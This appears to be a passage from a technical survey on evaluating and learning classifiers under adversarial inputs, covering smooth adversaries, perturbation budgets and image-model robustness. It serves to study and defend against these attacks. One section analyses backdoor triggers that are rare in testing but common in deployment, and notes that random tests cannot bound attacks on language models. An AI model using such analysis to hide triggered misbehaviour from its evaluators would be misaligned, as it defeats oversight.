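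For real-valued spam cut-offs, an adversary can otherwise use bisection to force mistakes forever, but a simple rule limits both mistakes and needless declines if the provider knows the distribution of ordinary mail. The correct cut-off lies somewhere in an undecided range of scores. Let $r$ be the probability that an ordinary email falls in that range. While $r$ exceeds one in a million, the filter answers every email. A score in the undecided range divides it in two, and the filter gives the label that would be correct if the cut-off were in the part where ordinary mail is more likely to fall. A mistake rules out that part and at least halves $r$, so there can be at most 20 mistakes. Once $r$ is one in a million or less, the filter declines every email in the undecided range. Over a stream of a million emails, it therefore needlessly declines at most one ordinary email on average. The adversary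 can keep sending emails at the midpoint of the range, but the filter can decline those without penalty.

Goel and colleagues extend this idea to every class of finite VC dimension $d$, with a total error of order $d^2\log T$. They replace $r$ with the probability that the remaining rules shatter $k$ random ordinary inputs, starting from $k = d$ and moving to a smaller $k$ whenever this probability becomes very small. Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, reduced the bound to order $d\log T$ by tracking all these probabilities at once. If $V$ is the set of remaining rules and $\rho_k(V)$ the probability that it shatters $k$ ordinary inputs, they use the weighted sum

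$$\Theta_\beta(V) = \sum_{k=0}^{d}\beta^k\rho_k(V).$$

This sum is at most $(1+\beta)^d$ at the start and never falls below 1. The learner declines an input if both labels would leave the sum large, and otherwise gives the label that leaves it larger. Each mistake then reduces the sum by at least a quarter, so the learner makes at most $d\ln(1+\beta)/\ln(4/3)$ mistakes. The expected number of ordinary inputs it declines is at most $2T/\beta$. Over a million rounds, with $\beta = T$ and $d = 20$, the learner makes at most 960 mistakes and declines at most two ordinary inputs in expectation, regardless of the Littlestone dimension or how many inputs the adversary inserts.

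The guarantee is much weaker if the learner doesn't know the distribution of ordinary inputs. Blanchard and colleagues show that if the adversary fixes its inputs in advance, a learner can keep mistakes to order $T^\alpha$ and needless refusals to order $dT^{1-\alpha}$, for any $\alpha$ from 0 up to but not including 1, and that no learner can do better for every class. With $d = 1$ and a million rounds, the learner could make about 1,000 of each, or 32 mistakes and 32,000 needless refusals, up to constants. Knowing the distribution reduces both numbers to a few dozen or fewer. A mail provider may know it from years of records, provided spammers did not contribute too many of them.

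When the adversary adapts and the distribution is unknown, the results cover fewer classes. For linear classifiers with $m$ inputs, Blanchard and colleagues' bounds include a term of order $m^5\log^5 T$. With two inputs and a million rounds, this term is about 16 million before constants, which exceeds the number of rounds, so the bound is informative only for much longer streams.

Labels also remain a difficulty. Blanchard and colleagues have in mind a processor that either guesses which way a program will branch or waits, and finds out the right answer moments later in either case. A chatbot that refuses a request doesn't find out the right answer. Their results for unknown distributions mostly still hold if the learner sees no label after declining, and *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) extends the setting to noisy labels. But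 the learner still has to find out when an answer it gave was wrong.

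## Attackers who can shift the input distribution only so far

The proposed bound fails against attackers who can send the same email over and over, however rare it is in ordinary mail. Some attackers have less control. For example, a spammer may be able to choose the language of a message but not its exact wording. If attackers are limited in this way, a random test does bound the adversarial failure rate of a frozen filter.

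Call an attacker σ-smooth, for some σ between 0 and 1, if no set of emails is more than $1/\sigma$ times as likely to come from the attacker as from the evaluation distribution $D$. Writing $\mu$ for the attacker's distribution, this means

$$\mu(A) \le \frac{D(A)}{\sigma} \quad \text{for every set } A.$$

At $\sigma = 1$ the attacker can only send ordinary mail, and as σ approaches 0 the restriction disappears.

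### From a random test to a limit on attacks

The set $B$ of emails that the filter missorts is one of the sets $A$, so

$$p_{\text{adv}} \le \frac{p}{\sigma}.$$

Suppose 2% of ordinary mail is in Portuguese and a spammer sends random Portuguese emails. This spammer is 0.02-smooth. After 10,000 tests without a failure, $p$ is at most 0.0003 by the rule of three, so the spammer's success rate is at most 1.5%. Applying the rule to 200 Portuguese test emails gave the same figure, but the new bound covers every group that makes up at least 2% of ordinary mail, including groups nobody thought to check.

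The bound weakens quickly as the attacker gains control. At $\sigma = 0.001$, the same 10,000 tests limit the adversarial failure rate to 30%. At $\sigma = 0.0001$, the formula gives 300%, which places no limit on the failure rate. Lowering the limit to 1% at $\sigma = 0.001$ would require 300,000 tests without a failure.

No other analysis of the same tests can improve on the 30% limit. A filter with $p$ just under 0.0003 passes all 10,000 tests slightly more than 5% of the time. An attacker with $\sigma = 0.001$ can make the emails this filter missorts a thousand times as common as in ordinary mail, so the filter fails almost 30% of the time under attack. Any method that gave a clearly lower limit whenever all the tests passed would be wrong about this filter more than 5% of the time.

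Restricting the attacker also shrinks the overstatement in the earlier counterexamples. In the two-rule class, the frozen filter failed only on emails that score exactly 0.5, which have probability zero. A σ-smooth attacker can never send one, so the overstatement falls from 1 to 0. For a learned cut-off with a blind spot of probability 0.0001, an attacker with $\sigma = 0.001$ succeeds at most 10% of the time, while an unrestricted attacker always succeeds.

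We can picture σ as a limit on how many emails an attacker can search through. Suppose an attacker can only collect $k$ random ordinary emails and send one of them. Block and Polyanskiy (2023), in *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling*, note that however the attacker chooses, no email is more than $k$ times as likely to be sent as to appear in a single random draw, so the attacker is $1/k$-smooth. Conversely, someone who collects about $3/\sigma$ ordinary emails can imitate any σ-smooth attacker with 95% probability, by accepting each email with a probability proportional to how much that attacker favours it. An attacker with $\sigma = 0.001$ is therefore roughly as powerful as one who picks from a few thousand ordinary emails.

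For a language model that samples its answers, $p/\sigma$ is still an upper bound on the average elicitation probability, but the true worst case, which is the average over the worst share $\sigma$ of prompts, may be much lower. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, study this quantity for groups that make up at least a share $\alpha$ of the data, which is the same restriction with $\alpha = \sigma$. Suppose one model always fails on 0.03% of prompts and never on the rest, while another fails 0.03% of the time on every prompt. Both have $p = 0.0003$, but an attacker with $\sigma = 0.001$ can raise the first model's failure rate to 30% and can't raise the second's.

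A test with one answer per prompt can't distinguish these two models. Li and colleagues train a separate model to predict the loss from chosen attributes of the input, average its predictions over the fraction $\alpha$ of inputs with the highest predicted loss, and correct that average for prediction errors.

### Learning against a smooth adversary

Now suppose the filter keeps learning and a σ-smooth adversary picks the emails. Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty (2021), in *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries*, show that the best regret for the hardest class of VC dimension $d$ is of order

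$$\sqrt{T\,d\,\log(1/\sigma)},$$

ignoring factors that are logarithmic in $T$. The Littlestone dimension no longer appears, so even real-valued cut-offs become learnable. The result requires the learner to know the distribution of ordinary mail.

The learner first replaces the infinite class with a finite list. For cut-offs, it can divide ordinary mail by score into a million equally likely slices and keep one cut-off per slice. Every possible cut-off then agrees with some cut-off on the list on all but at most one in a million ordinary emails. If $\sigma = 0.001$, the adversary can place an email in a given slice with probability at most 0.001 per round, or about 1,000 times in a million rounds. Choosing among a million cut-offs adds at most about 2,600 mistakes, by the bound for finite classes. Total regret is therefore below about 4,000, while an unrestricted adversary could force half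 a million mistakes.

For richer classes there may be infinitely many regions to control, and an adaptive adversary can make later emails depend on earlier ones. Haghtalab and colleagues deal with this by a coupling, a way of generating two random processes together so that one can be compared with the other. In the simplest case, the adversary picks a set $S$ that contains a share σ of ordinary mail and sends a random email from it. The following procedure produces the same kind of email:

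1. Draw $k$ random ordinary emails.
2. If any of them belong to $S$, send one of those at random.
3. If none do, draw a fresh email from $S$ and send that.

Either way, the email sent is a random member of $S$, as the adversary intended. But the $k$ emails are i.i.d. draws from ordinary mail, whatever $S$ is, and they include the email sent unless step 3 was needed, which happens with probability $(1-\sigma)^k$. Over $T$ rounds, with a new $S$ each time, all the adversary's emails come from a pool of $kT$ ordinary ones with probability at least $1 - T(1-\sigma)^k$. For a million rounds with $\sigma = 0.001$ and $k = 17{,}000$, this probability is more than 95%.

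No region can then contain more of the adversary's emails than of the pool's. Since the pool is i.i.d., VC theory limits how many of its emails fall in every relevant region at once. The argument extends to every σ-smooth adversary because each σ-smooth distribution is a mixture of random draws from sets like $S$.

This also explains why σ appears only inside a logarithm. If the adversary can concentrate ten times as strongly, the learner can make its slices ten times thinner. The list of cut-offs becomes ten times longer, but regret depends on the logarithm of its length. A frozen filter can't adjust. Its failure set keeps the probability $p$ it had when training stopped, so ten times the concentration can mean ten times the failure rate.

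### A factor of four and a factor of a million

At $\sigma = 10^{-6}$, $\sqrt{\ln(1/\sigma)}$ is about 3.7, so the attacker makes the learning rate worse by a factor of about 4. The same attacker can raise the failure rate of a frozen filter with $p = 10^{-6}$ from one email in a million to every email.

More training data doesn't make the two quantities match. After $n$ random emails, a learned cut-off typically has a blind spot of probability about $1/n$. For cut-offs, the formula gives a corresponding learning-rate gap between a σ-smooth adversary and i.i.d. data of about $2.7/\sqrt{n}$ at $\sigma = 10^{-6}$, ignoring constants and logarithms of $n$.

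| Training emails | Failure rate on ordinary mail | Highest failure rate under attack | Learning-rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.0001% | 100% | 0.27% |
| 100 million | 0.000001% | 1% | 0.027% |
| 10 billion | 0.00000001% | 0.01% | 0.0027% |
| 1 trillion | 0.0000000001% | 0.0001% | 0.00027% |

The overstatement is about 370 times the gap in the top row and about a third of the gap in the bottom row. If σ shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, the overstatement stays near 1 while the gap goes to zero. So no constant $C$ makes the proposed bound hold for smooth attackers either.

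The factor of 4 depends on the learner knowing $D$. *Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning without Knowledge of the Base Measure* (Blanchard, 2024) shows that without this knowledge, the best regret for the hardest class is of order $\sqrt{dT/\sigma}$, up to logarithmic factors. At $\sigma = 10^{-6}$, the factor becomes 1,000. Over a million rounds, Blanchard's lower bound is about 42,000 mistakes, even if some rule in the class is perfect.

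With this larger rate, the proposed bound can hold for well-trained filters. If $p$ is about $d/n$, the failure rate under attack is at most about $d/(\sigma n)$. When $d/(\sigma n)$ is below 1, it is smaller than the regret per round, $\sqrt{d/(\sigma n)}$. But $p/\sigma$ is a tighter bound, and the evaluator could have used it directly.

The bound still fails for filters that stop improving. Suppose every filter in the class missorts the same 0.1% of ordinary mail, such as spam that copies a newsletter. At $\sigma = 0.001$, an attacker can send only these emails, so the failure rate under attack is 100% however much training data the provider collects. Yet after a billion emails, the regret per round is about 0.001, up to constants and logarithms, and it keeps shrinking.

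### Looser limits on the attacker

σ-smoothness is a strict condition because a single tiny region that the attacker favours too much violates it. Block and Polyanskiy give the example of an adversary whose inputs pick up a little Gaussian noise. Compared with a fixed Gaussian distribution, some inputs may then be more likely by an unlimited factor. Their weaker conditions use divergences, which average over the ratio $r(x)$ between an input's probability under the attacker and under $D$.

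The Rényi divergence of order $\lambda > 1$, written $D_\lambda$, limits the average of $r^\lambda$ over ordinary inputs. Hölder's inequality then gives

$$p_{\text{adv}} \le \big(e^{D_\lambda}\,p\big)^{(\lambda-1)/\lambda}.$$

As $\lambda$ grows, this bound approaches $e^{D_\lambda}p$, which is $p/\sigma$ with $e^{D_\lambda}$ in place of $1/\sigma$. At $\lambda = 2$, the bound is $\sqrt{e^{D_2}p}$. With $e^{D_2} = 1000$ and $p = 0.0003$, that is 55%, compared with 30% for $p/\sigma$ when $1/\sigma = 1000$. A hundred times as many clean tests would lower the 55% only tenfold, to 5.5%, because the bound scales with the square root of $p$.

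The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence averages the logarithm of $r$ over the attacker's inputs. If it is at most $K$, the highest possible failure rate $q$ satisfies

$$q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p} \le K.$$

For $K = 1$ and $p = 0.0003$, $q$ can be as high as 18%. Running a hundred times as many tests lowers this limit only to 10.5%, and lowering it to 1% would take more than $10^{46}$ tests without a failure.

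A limit on total variation distance is even weaker. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set. An attacker limited to a distance of 0.1 can replace 10% of ordinary mail with anything, so the failure rate can reach 10% however small $p$ is.

The table shows these limits alongside the regret growth that Block and Polyanskiy found, ignoring logarithmic factors. The budgets in different rows aren't equivalent, so the useful comparison is within each row.

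| Limit on the attacker | Growth of regret | Highest failure rate if $p = 0.0003$ | Highest failure rate if $p = 0.000003$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\sigma = 0.001$ | $\sqrt{T}$ | 30% | 0.3% |
| Rényi order 2, $e^{D_2} = 1000$ | $\sqrt{T}$ | 55% | 5.5% |
| KL at most 1 | at most $T^{2/3}$ | 18% | 10.5% |
| Total variation at most 0.1 | $T$, for cut-offs | 10% | 10% |

Replacing σ-smoothness with a Rényi limit raises the learner's regret by only a constant factor for a fixed λ, but it makes extra testing much less effective. Under a KL limit, regret per round still goes to zero like $T^{-1/3}$, while the bound on a frozen model's failures falls only logarithmically with the number of tests. Learning and testing both fail only under a total variation limit, which lets the adversary play the bisection game in 10% of the rounds.

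### Conditions for learning and for useful tests

Blanchard and colleagues, in their 2026 work on distributional constraints, identify which limits on an adversary make every class of finite VC dimension learnable. There must be a base distribution $\mu_0$ and a function $\rho$, with $\rho(\varepsilon)$ going to zero as $\varepsilon$ does, such that every distribution $\mu$ the adversary may use satisfies

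$$\mu(A) \le \rho\big(\mu_0(A)\big) \quad \text{for every set } A.$$

If this fails, the adversary has infinitely many separate regions to choose from and can hit any one of them with at least some fixed probability. It can then use bisection on these regions instead of on single emails.

The condition is useful for testing too. If $\mu_0$ is the evaluation distribution, then $p_{\text{adv}} \le \rho(p)$, so enough clean tests can bound the adversarial failure rate as tightly as the evaluator likes. This connects whether learning is possible with whether robustness is possible, but not how fast either happens. The connection no longer holds if $\mu_0$ is some other distribution. Suppose the test emails are all in English and the attacker can only send random Portuguese ones. Learning from the attacker's emails is then ordinary i.i.d. learning, but the English tests don't bound the failure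 rate on Portuguese emails.

The condition can be weaker for a particular class. Blanchard and Kpotufe (2025), in *Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning*, show that learnability depends on how much probability the adversary can put on regions where two rules in the class disagree. If every cut-off in the class is above 0.5, an adversary who fully controls emails scoring below 0.2 gains nothing, because all the filters classify those emails the same way.

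When the adversary fixes its distributions in advance, learnability depends on the depth of a tree like Littlestone's, except that each node holds a disagreement region the adversary can hit with at least a given probability, instead of a single email. Blanchard and Kpotufe show that linear classifiers are learnable exactly when cut-offs are learnable along each direction separately. If the correct rule belongs to the class, the frozen filter's failure set is also a disagreement region, so an evaluator only needs the limit on the attacker to hold for regions of that kind.

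Raman, Subedi and Tewari (2024), in *Smoothed Online Classification can be Harder than Batch Classification*, found a learning-rate gap that exists even when the inputs don't shift. They constructed a class with infinitely many possible labels that is learnable from i.i.d. examples but not in the smoothed game, even at $\sigma = 1$, where the inputs are ordinary random draws and the adversary chooses only the labels, after seeing all the inputs. At $\sigma = 1$, an i.i.d. evaluation doesn't overstate a frozen model's robustness, so the gap is positive although the overstatement is zero. With finitely many labels, every class that is learnable from i.i.d. examples is also learnable in the smoothed game.

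A learner can have low regret even against an unrestricted adversary if it is compared with an easier benchmark. For cut-offs, *Beyond Worst-Case Online Classification* (Montasser, Shetty and Zhivotovskiy, 2025) sets the benchmark at the number of mistakes the best cut-off would make if every score could shift by up to 0.001 in the worst direction. Over a million emails, the learner makes at most about 2,700 more mistakes than this benchmark. A frozen filter facing the same adversary can still misclassify every email.

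### Triggers that are rare in testing and common in use

The $p/\sigma$ bound limits how much worse a model can do under attack, and Srivastava asks how much a tester must miss. The earlier version of Srivastava's bound, for two models that differ only on trigger inputs, assumed that every input in deployment is a trigger. In general, triggers have probability $\varepsilon$ in testing and $\delta$ in deployment. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car whose test drives include almost no snow, and whose owner lives where it snows constantly. If $L$ is the difference in expected loss between trigger inputs and other inputs, any estimate of deployment risk from $m$ random tests is off by at least

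$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m$$

on average over the two models.

The proof reduces estimation to guessing which of the two models is being tested. Their deployment risks differ by at least $\delta L$, so an estimate on the wrong side of the midpoint is off by at least $\delta L/2$. With probability $(1-\varepsilon)^m$ the tests contain no trigger, and the tester can then do no better than a coin flip. The expected error is therefore at least $\delta L/2$ times half of $(1-\varepsilon)^m$. With $\varepsilon = 0.00001$, $\delta = 0.5$, $L = 1$ and 10,000 tests, the expected error is at least 11 percentage points. Such a shift requires σ to be at most $\varepsilon/\delta = 0.00002$, and at that σ the $p/\sigma$ bound is also uninformative after 10,000 tests.

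For testers who choose each input in the light of earlier answers, Srivastava's bound is

$$\frac{\varepsilon L}{4}(1-m\varepsilon).$$

With the same numbers, this is only about two in a million. The proof uses a random hash function to place the triggers, so every new input has the same chance $\varepsilon$ of being a trigger, whatever the tester has learned. But a deployment distribution chosen without knowledge of the hash function also produces triggers with probability $\varepsilon$ on average, so the tester misses only a small risk. For $\delta$ to be much larger than $\varepsilon$, someone must know where the triggers are, as in Srivastava's cryptographic construction.

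Most failures aren't scattered like this. A learned cut-off, for example, misclassifies inputs in a single interval, so an evaluator who chooses inputs could find that interval by bisection as quickly as a spammer can.

Srivastava's assumptions also exclude several things that help real testers. The unsafe model must behave exactly like the safe one on every input that isn't a trigger, so no near misses can warn testers. Testers also see no deployment data, so they can't audit live traffic. The models are worst cases, and Srivastava notes that the bounds don't imply that typical trained models have such triggers.

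Srivastava also considers testers who can use a probe inside the model to detect whether a trigger is active. If the probe is right 90% of the time, both when the trigger is active and when it isn't, about 62,000 samples each from deployment and testing are enough to estimate deployment risk to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. These sample sizes don't depend on $\varepsilon$, but much of this advantage comes from having deployment samples. If the tester can see whether the model failed on those samples, about 740 of them give the same guarantee without a probe, by Hoeffding's inequality.

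### Estimating σ for text prompts

An evaluator needs a value for σ to use the $p/\sigma$ bound, and for exact text σ is too small for the bound to be useful. Suppose each word of a 50-word prompt has a one-in-twenty chance of following the words before it. The whole prompt then has probability $20^{-50}$, or about $10^{-65}$. An attacker who always sends this prompt has a σ of at most $10^{-65}$, even if the prompt is an ordinary question. Prompts optimized by an algorithm can be even rarer. A string of 20 tokens (the word pieces that a language model reads) has probability $10^{-100}$ if it is no more likely than any other 20-token string from a vocabulary of 100,000. No random test can show that $p$ is small enough to offset such a small σ.

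In some settings, noise guarantees a larger σ. Smoothed analysis began with inputs that natural noise, such as measurement error, perturbs slightly. But a typed prompt normally reaches the model exactly as the attacker wrote it.

Evaluators can get larger values by describing inputs more coarsely. A spam email may have unique wording but the same score as many ordinary emails. If the filter's decision depends only on the score, evaluators can describe emails by their scores alone, and a spammer who can't control the score precisely may then be smooth. No one knows of a comparable score that determines when language models fail.

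Data on past attacks can show that σ is small but not that it is large. Suppose 30% of recorded attack prompts contain encoded text, compared with 0.01% of ordinary prompts. Then σ is at most about 0.0003 for these attackers. To put a lower bound on σ, an evaluator would have to rule out every rare kind of prompt that an attacker might favour. A kind that never appears in a sample of 10,000 ordinary prompts could have a probability of 0.0003 or zero.

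Learners can avoid this problem. *Oracle-Efficient and Parameter-Free Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning* (Voitovych, Block and colleagues, 2026) describes an algorithm that in each round picks the rule that best fits the past examples after adding random noise to their losses. Its regret is of order $d\sqrt{T/\sigma}$, ignoring logarithms, although it is given neither σ nor the base distribution. Evaluators of a frozen model cannot avoid the problem, because the limit they want to report depends on σ.

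Li and colleagues suggest choosing the group size from domain knowledge. For a model that predicts doses of the blood thinner warfarin, they use 5%, the share of the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or older. If no size is easy to justify, the evaluator can instead fix an acceptable failure rate and report the smallest group size for which the model meets it. After 10,000 tests without a failure, a developer could say with 95% confidence that the model fails at most 1% of the time in any group that makes up at least 3% of test traffic. This claim requires no estimate of σ, but it doesn't cover an attacker who keeps sending one unusual prompt.

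Evaluators can also increase σ by changing the test distribution. If half of the test prompts are random draws from a collection of known attacks, an attacker who draws from the same collection is 0.5-smooth, and the failure rate under attack is at most twice the rate in the test. The 2026 proof by Blanchard and colleagues similarly builds its base distribution by mixing distributions the adversary might use. But the evaluator has to choose the mixture before the attack, and an attacker who later invents a new kind of prompt may again have a σ close to zero.

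## Attackers who can change a test input only slightly

In much research on adversarial examples, attackers can instead make only small changes to a random input. Such an attacker need not be σ-smooth, because a failure set with tiny probability may still be close to most ordinary inputs.

The perturbation budget $b$ is the largest change the attacker may make. An input is vulnerable if the model fails on it or on something within distance $b$ of it. The robust error is the probability of drawing a vulnerable input:

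$$p_b = \Pr_{x \sim D}\big[\text{some } x' \text{ with } \|x' - x\| \le b \text{ lies in } B\big].$$

Let $p_b$ be the adversarial failure rate against attackers with budget $b$. When the budget is zero, $p_b$ equals the i.i.d. failure rate $p$. An i.i.d. evaluation overstates robustness to attackers with budget $b$ by $p_b - p$.

### Random noise and chosen changes

Suppose a model gives each input $x$ of 10,000 numbers a score $\langle w, x\rangle$, where the weight vector $w$ has length 1, and answers "yes" if the score is positive. It correctly answers "yes" to an input $x_0$ with score $6s$, and we add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $s$ to every coordinate of $x_0$. Because $w$ has length 1, the score changes by a Gaussian amount that also has standard deviation $s$. The answer flips only if the score falls by more than $6s$, which happens about once in a billion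 trials.

An attacker can flip the answer by subtracting slightly more than $6s \cdot w$, a change of length about $6s$. The noise has a typical length of $s\sqrt{10{,}000} = 100s$, so the attacker's change is about 6% as long. If all the weights have the same size, each coordinate moves by about $0.06s$. The noise barely changes the score because almost all of its length lies in directions that don't affect it.

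Now let the evaluation distribution consist of noisy copies of $x_0$, all of which should get a "yes". An evaluator who tests 10,000 of them will almost certainly see no failures. The distance from a noisy copy to the decision boundary is Gaussian with mean $6s$ and standard deviation $s$. The robust error for an attack budget $b$ is therefore $\Phi(b/s - 6)$, where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below $t$. This error is 50% when $b = 6s$ and 98% when $b = 8s$.

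The example also counts against the proposed bound, because linear predictors learn almost as fast from adversarial data as from random data when the loss is convex, as the hinge loss is. Here the hinge loss is zero for a correct answer with a score at least $6s$ from the boundary, and it rises steadily as the score moves the wrong way, reaching 1 at the boundary. With inputs about $100s$ long, the regret bound for linear predictors limits the learning-rate gap to about $33/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ examples, or 0.0033 after 100 million. But an attacker with a budget of $8s$ raises the frozen model's average hinge loss by more than 1, whatever $T$ is, so the ratio of overstatement to gap grows without limit as $T$ increases.

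### From errors in noise to the nearest failure

The calculation also works backwards. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, use it to estimate how far an input is from its nearest failure. If the failure set is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary, and the model fails on a share $p$ of noisy copies of $x_0$, the distance is

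$$d(x_0, B) = -s\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

For example, a 1% error rate in noise of scale 0.1 means the nearest failure is at a distance of 0.23. The formula doesn't include the number of dimensions, but the length of the noise depends on it. Each picture in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, consists of 3,072 numbers, so noise of this scale has a typical length of 5.5. The nearest failure is then 24 times closer to the original picture than a typical noisy copy is.

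The formula fits many neural networks well, even though their boundaries aren't flat. For each test picture, Ford and colleagues found the noise scale at which a model erred 1% of the time, then searched for the nearest error by repeatedly nudging the picture in the direction that increases the model's loss. Most results on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, were close to the formula's prediction. The CIFAR-10 model that deviated most had been trained on attacked pictures, and its errors were farther away than predicted.

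Testing models on inputs with random noise can also expose defences that don't work. Several published defences had seemed robust only because they hid the gradients that attacks rely on, and none of them reduced errors on noisy inputs. One exception is a model trained on adversarial MNIST images of handwritten digits, which became more robust to small changes without improving on noisy inputs.

If an evaluator knew that the failure set was a half-space, random tests would give a lower bound on how much an attacker must change the input to cause a failure. If 10,000 noisy copies of $x_0$ produced no failures, the failure probability $p$ would be at most 0.0003 with 95% confidence, so the nearest failure would be at least $3.4s$ away. A hundred times as many tests without a failure would raise this bound only to $4.5s$.

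For other shapes there is no such limit. Suppose the failure set is a thin flat sheet that passes very close to $x_0$. A sheet with a thickness of 2.5 billionths of $s$ has the same probability as the half-space in the first example, about one in a billion, but attackers can reach it far more easily:

| Budget | Robust error, half-space at distance $6s$ | Robust error, thin sheet near $x_0$ |
|---|---|---|
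| $s$ | 0.00003% | 68% |
| $2s$ | 0.003% | 95% |
| $4s$ | 2.3% | 99.99% |
| $8s$ | 98% | 100% |

The half-space column shows the best any model can do. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, among all failure sets with the same probability in Gaussian noise, a half-space has the smallest share of inputs within any given distance of it. Random tests in noise therefore give a lower bound on the damage an attacker can do, but they give an upper bound only if the boundary is known to be nearly flat.

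### Concentration of measure

In many other high-dimensional distributions, nearly all inputs lie close to any set that contains at least half of the probability, a property known as concentration of measure. Let $\alpha(b)$ be the largest share of inputs that can lie farther than $b$ from a set of probability at least 1/2. In *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018) show that if $p > \alpha(b)$, then $p_b > 1/2$.

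To prove this by contradiction, suppose at least half of all inputs were farther than $b$ from every failure. All but a share $\alpha(b)$ of inputs would then lie within $b$ of that half. Failures make up more than a share $\alpha(b)$ of inputs, so at least one failure would lie within $b$ of that half, which contradicts the assumption.

For inputs made of $n$ independent parts, with distance measured by the number of parts that change, a classical inequality gives

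$$p_b \ge 1 - \frac{e^{-b^2/n}}{p}.$$

If each input has 10,000 parts and the model ordinarily fails on 1% of inputs, an attacker who can change 231 parts (2.3%) can make it fail on at least half of all inputs. An attacker who can change 304 parts can make it fail on at least 99%. Even if the model ordinarily fails on only one input in a billion, 463 changes are enough to make it fail on at least half.

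This is a lower bound on the overstatement, whereas the proposed bound is an upper one. At a budget of 231, any model with a 1% failure rate on such inputs has an overstatement of at least 49 percentage points, whichever class it comes from. A particular model's overstatement can be much larger, as with the thin sheet.

### How robust image models are

Real photographs may be less concentrated than these idealised inputs. In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) estimated the limit from real pictures by searching for failure sets with as few other pictures nearby as possible. They compared the result with a CIFAR-10 model trained on attacked pictures, where the attacker could change each colour value by up to 8/255 of its range, about 3%. The model failed on 12.7% of unaltered pictures and 53% of attacked ones. The search found a failure set that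 contained 14% of pictures and that an attacker could reach from only 29%. Concentration therefore doesn't explain most of the model's weakness. On MNIST, the model failed on 10.7% of attacked pictures, close to the 8.3% that the search found.

Training might never produce a model with such a failure set. The set could consist of pictures that are easy to classify, while real models mostly fail on ambiguous ones. In *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, Zhang and Evans (2021) therefore used labels from several people per picture to measure ambiguity, and searched only for failure sets about as ambiguous as real models' errors. For models that err on at least 8% of unaltered pictures, this lowered the estimated limit on accuracy under attack from 90% to 82%. The best model at the time reached 66%.

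Models have improved since then, but a large overstatement remains. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed 186 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that runs the same attacks on every model. At the 8/255 budget, the most robust CIFAR-10 model gets 93.6% of unaltered pictures right and 75.3% of attacked ones, an overstatement of at least 18 percentage points. The average overstatement across the 98 models in that category is 34 points, and a stronger attack could only increase both overstatements.

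In the same category, Bunzel also found that robust models were on average 7.6 points less accurate on unaltered pictures than ordinary models with the same or a similar architecture. Part of any reduction in overstatement can therefore come from a higher $p$. More training data may not remove this loss of accuracy. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, proved that for simple Gaussian data, extra examples can widen the difference in ordinary test loss between robust and standard models. The difference eventually shrinks again if the attacker is weak, but keeps growing towards a limit if the attacker is strong.

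Larger models and datasets are unlikely to remove the overstatement either. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained models of many sizes and extrapolated the results. They predict that accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 pictures will level off near 90%, and that reaching that level with current methods would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations.

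In a small study, people also scored only about 90% on such pictures, because roughly 10% of the attacked pictures no longer fit their original labels. For example, a horse might have become so unclear that "horse" was no longer the right answer. The usual measurement still counts any other answer as a failure, so some of the reported robust error arises only because the budget allows changes large enough to make the original label wrong. The definition of $p_b$ above avoids this in principle, because $B$ contains only inputs on which the model is actually wrong, but using it requires relabelling every altered picture.

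### Learning a robust rule from random examples

If attackers can change test inputs only slightly, "adversarial learning rate" could also refer to how quickly a learner finds a rule that withstands those changes. The training examples are still i.i.d., so this rate can be compared with that of ordinary learning by how many more examples it requires.

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) answers this for a simple case. Inputs come from two classes, centred on $\theta$ and $-\theta$, with Gaussian noise around each centre. A learner can reverse the sign of its examples from the second class, average all its examples, and use the result as its weight vector.

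Suppose there are 10,000 coordinates, each coordinate of $\theta$ is 1 or $-1$, and the noise has standard deviation 5. A single example gives weights that classify well over 99% of new inputs correctly, and the score for the correct label averages about 10,000. But the weights are mostly noise, with an average absolute value of about 4.1. An attacker who can change each coordinate by 0.25 can lower every score by $0.25 \times 4.1 \times 10{,}000$, or about 10,200, so about half of the attacks succeed. After ten examples, the average absolute weight is only 1.5, so the same attacker can lower scores by about 3,800 and almost no attacks succeed.

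In general, with $d$ coordinates, noise of order $d^{1/4}$ and a permitted change of $\varepsilon$ per coordinate, one example is enough for 1% ordinary error, while 1% robust error requires on the order of $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$ examples. With fewer than about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}/\log d$ examples, any learner's expected robust error is close to 1/2, because every coordinate of $\theta$ remains so uncertain that its best estimate is smaller than $\varepsilon$. An attacker can subtract this estimate from inputs of one class and add it to inputs of the other, and a learner that has seen only those examples then cannot tell the classes apart.

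How many extra examples robust learning needs depends on the data. Schmidt and colleagues also study inputs in which each coordinate is either 1 or $-1$. One example is again enough for ordinary learning, but here it is also enough for robust learning, because rounding each coordinate undoes any change smaller than 1. Linear rules cannot round, so they still need many more examples for robust learning.

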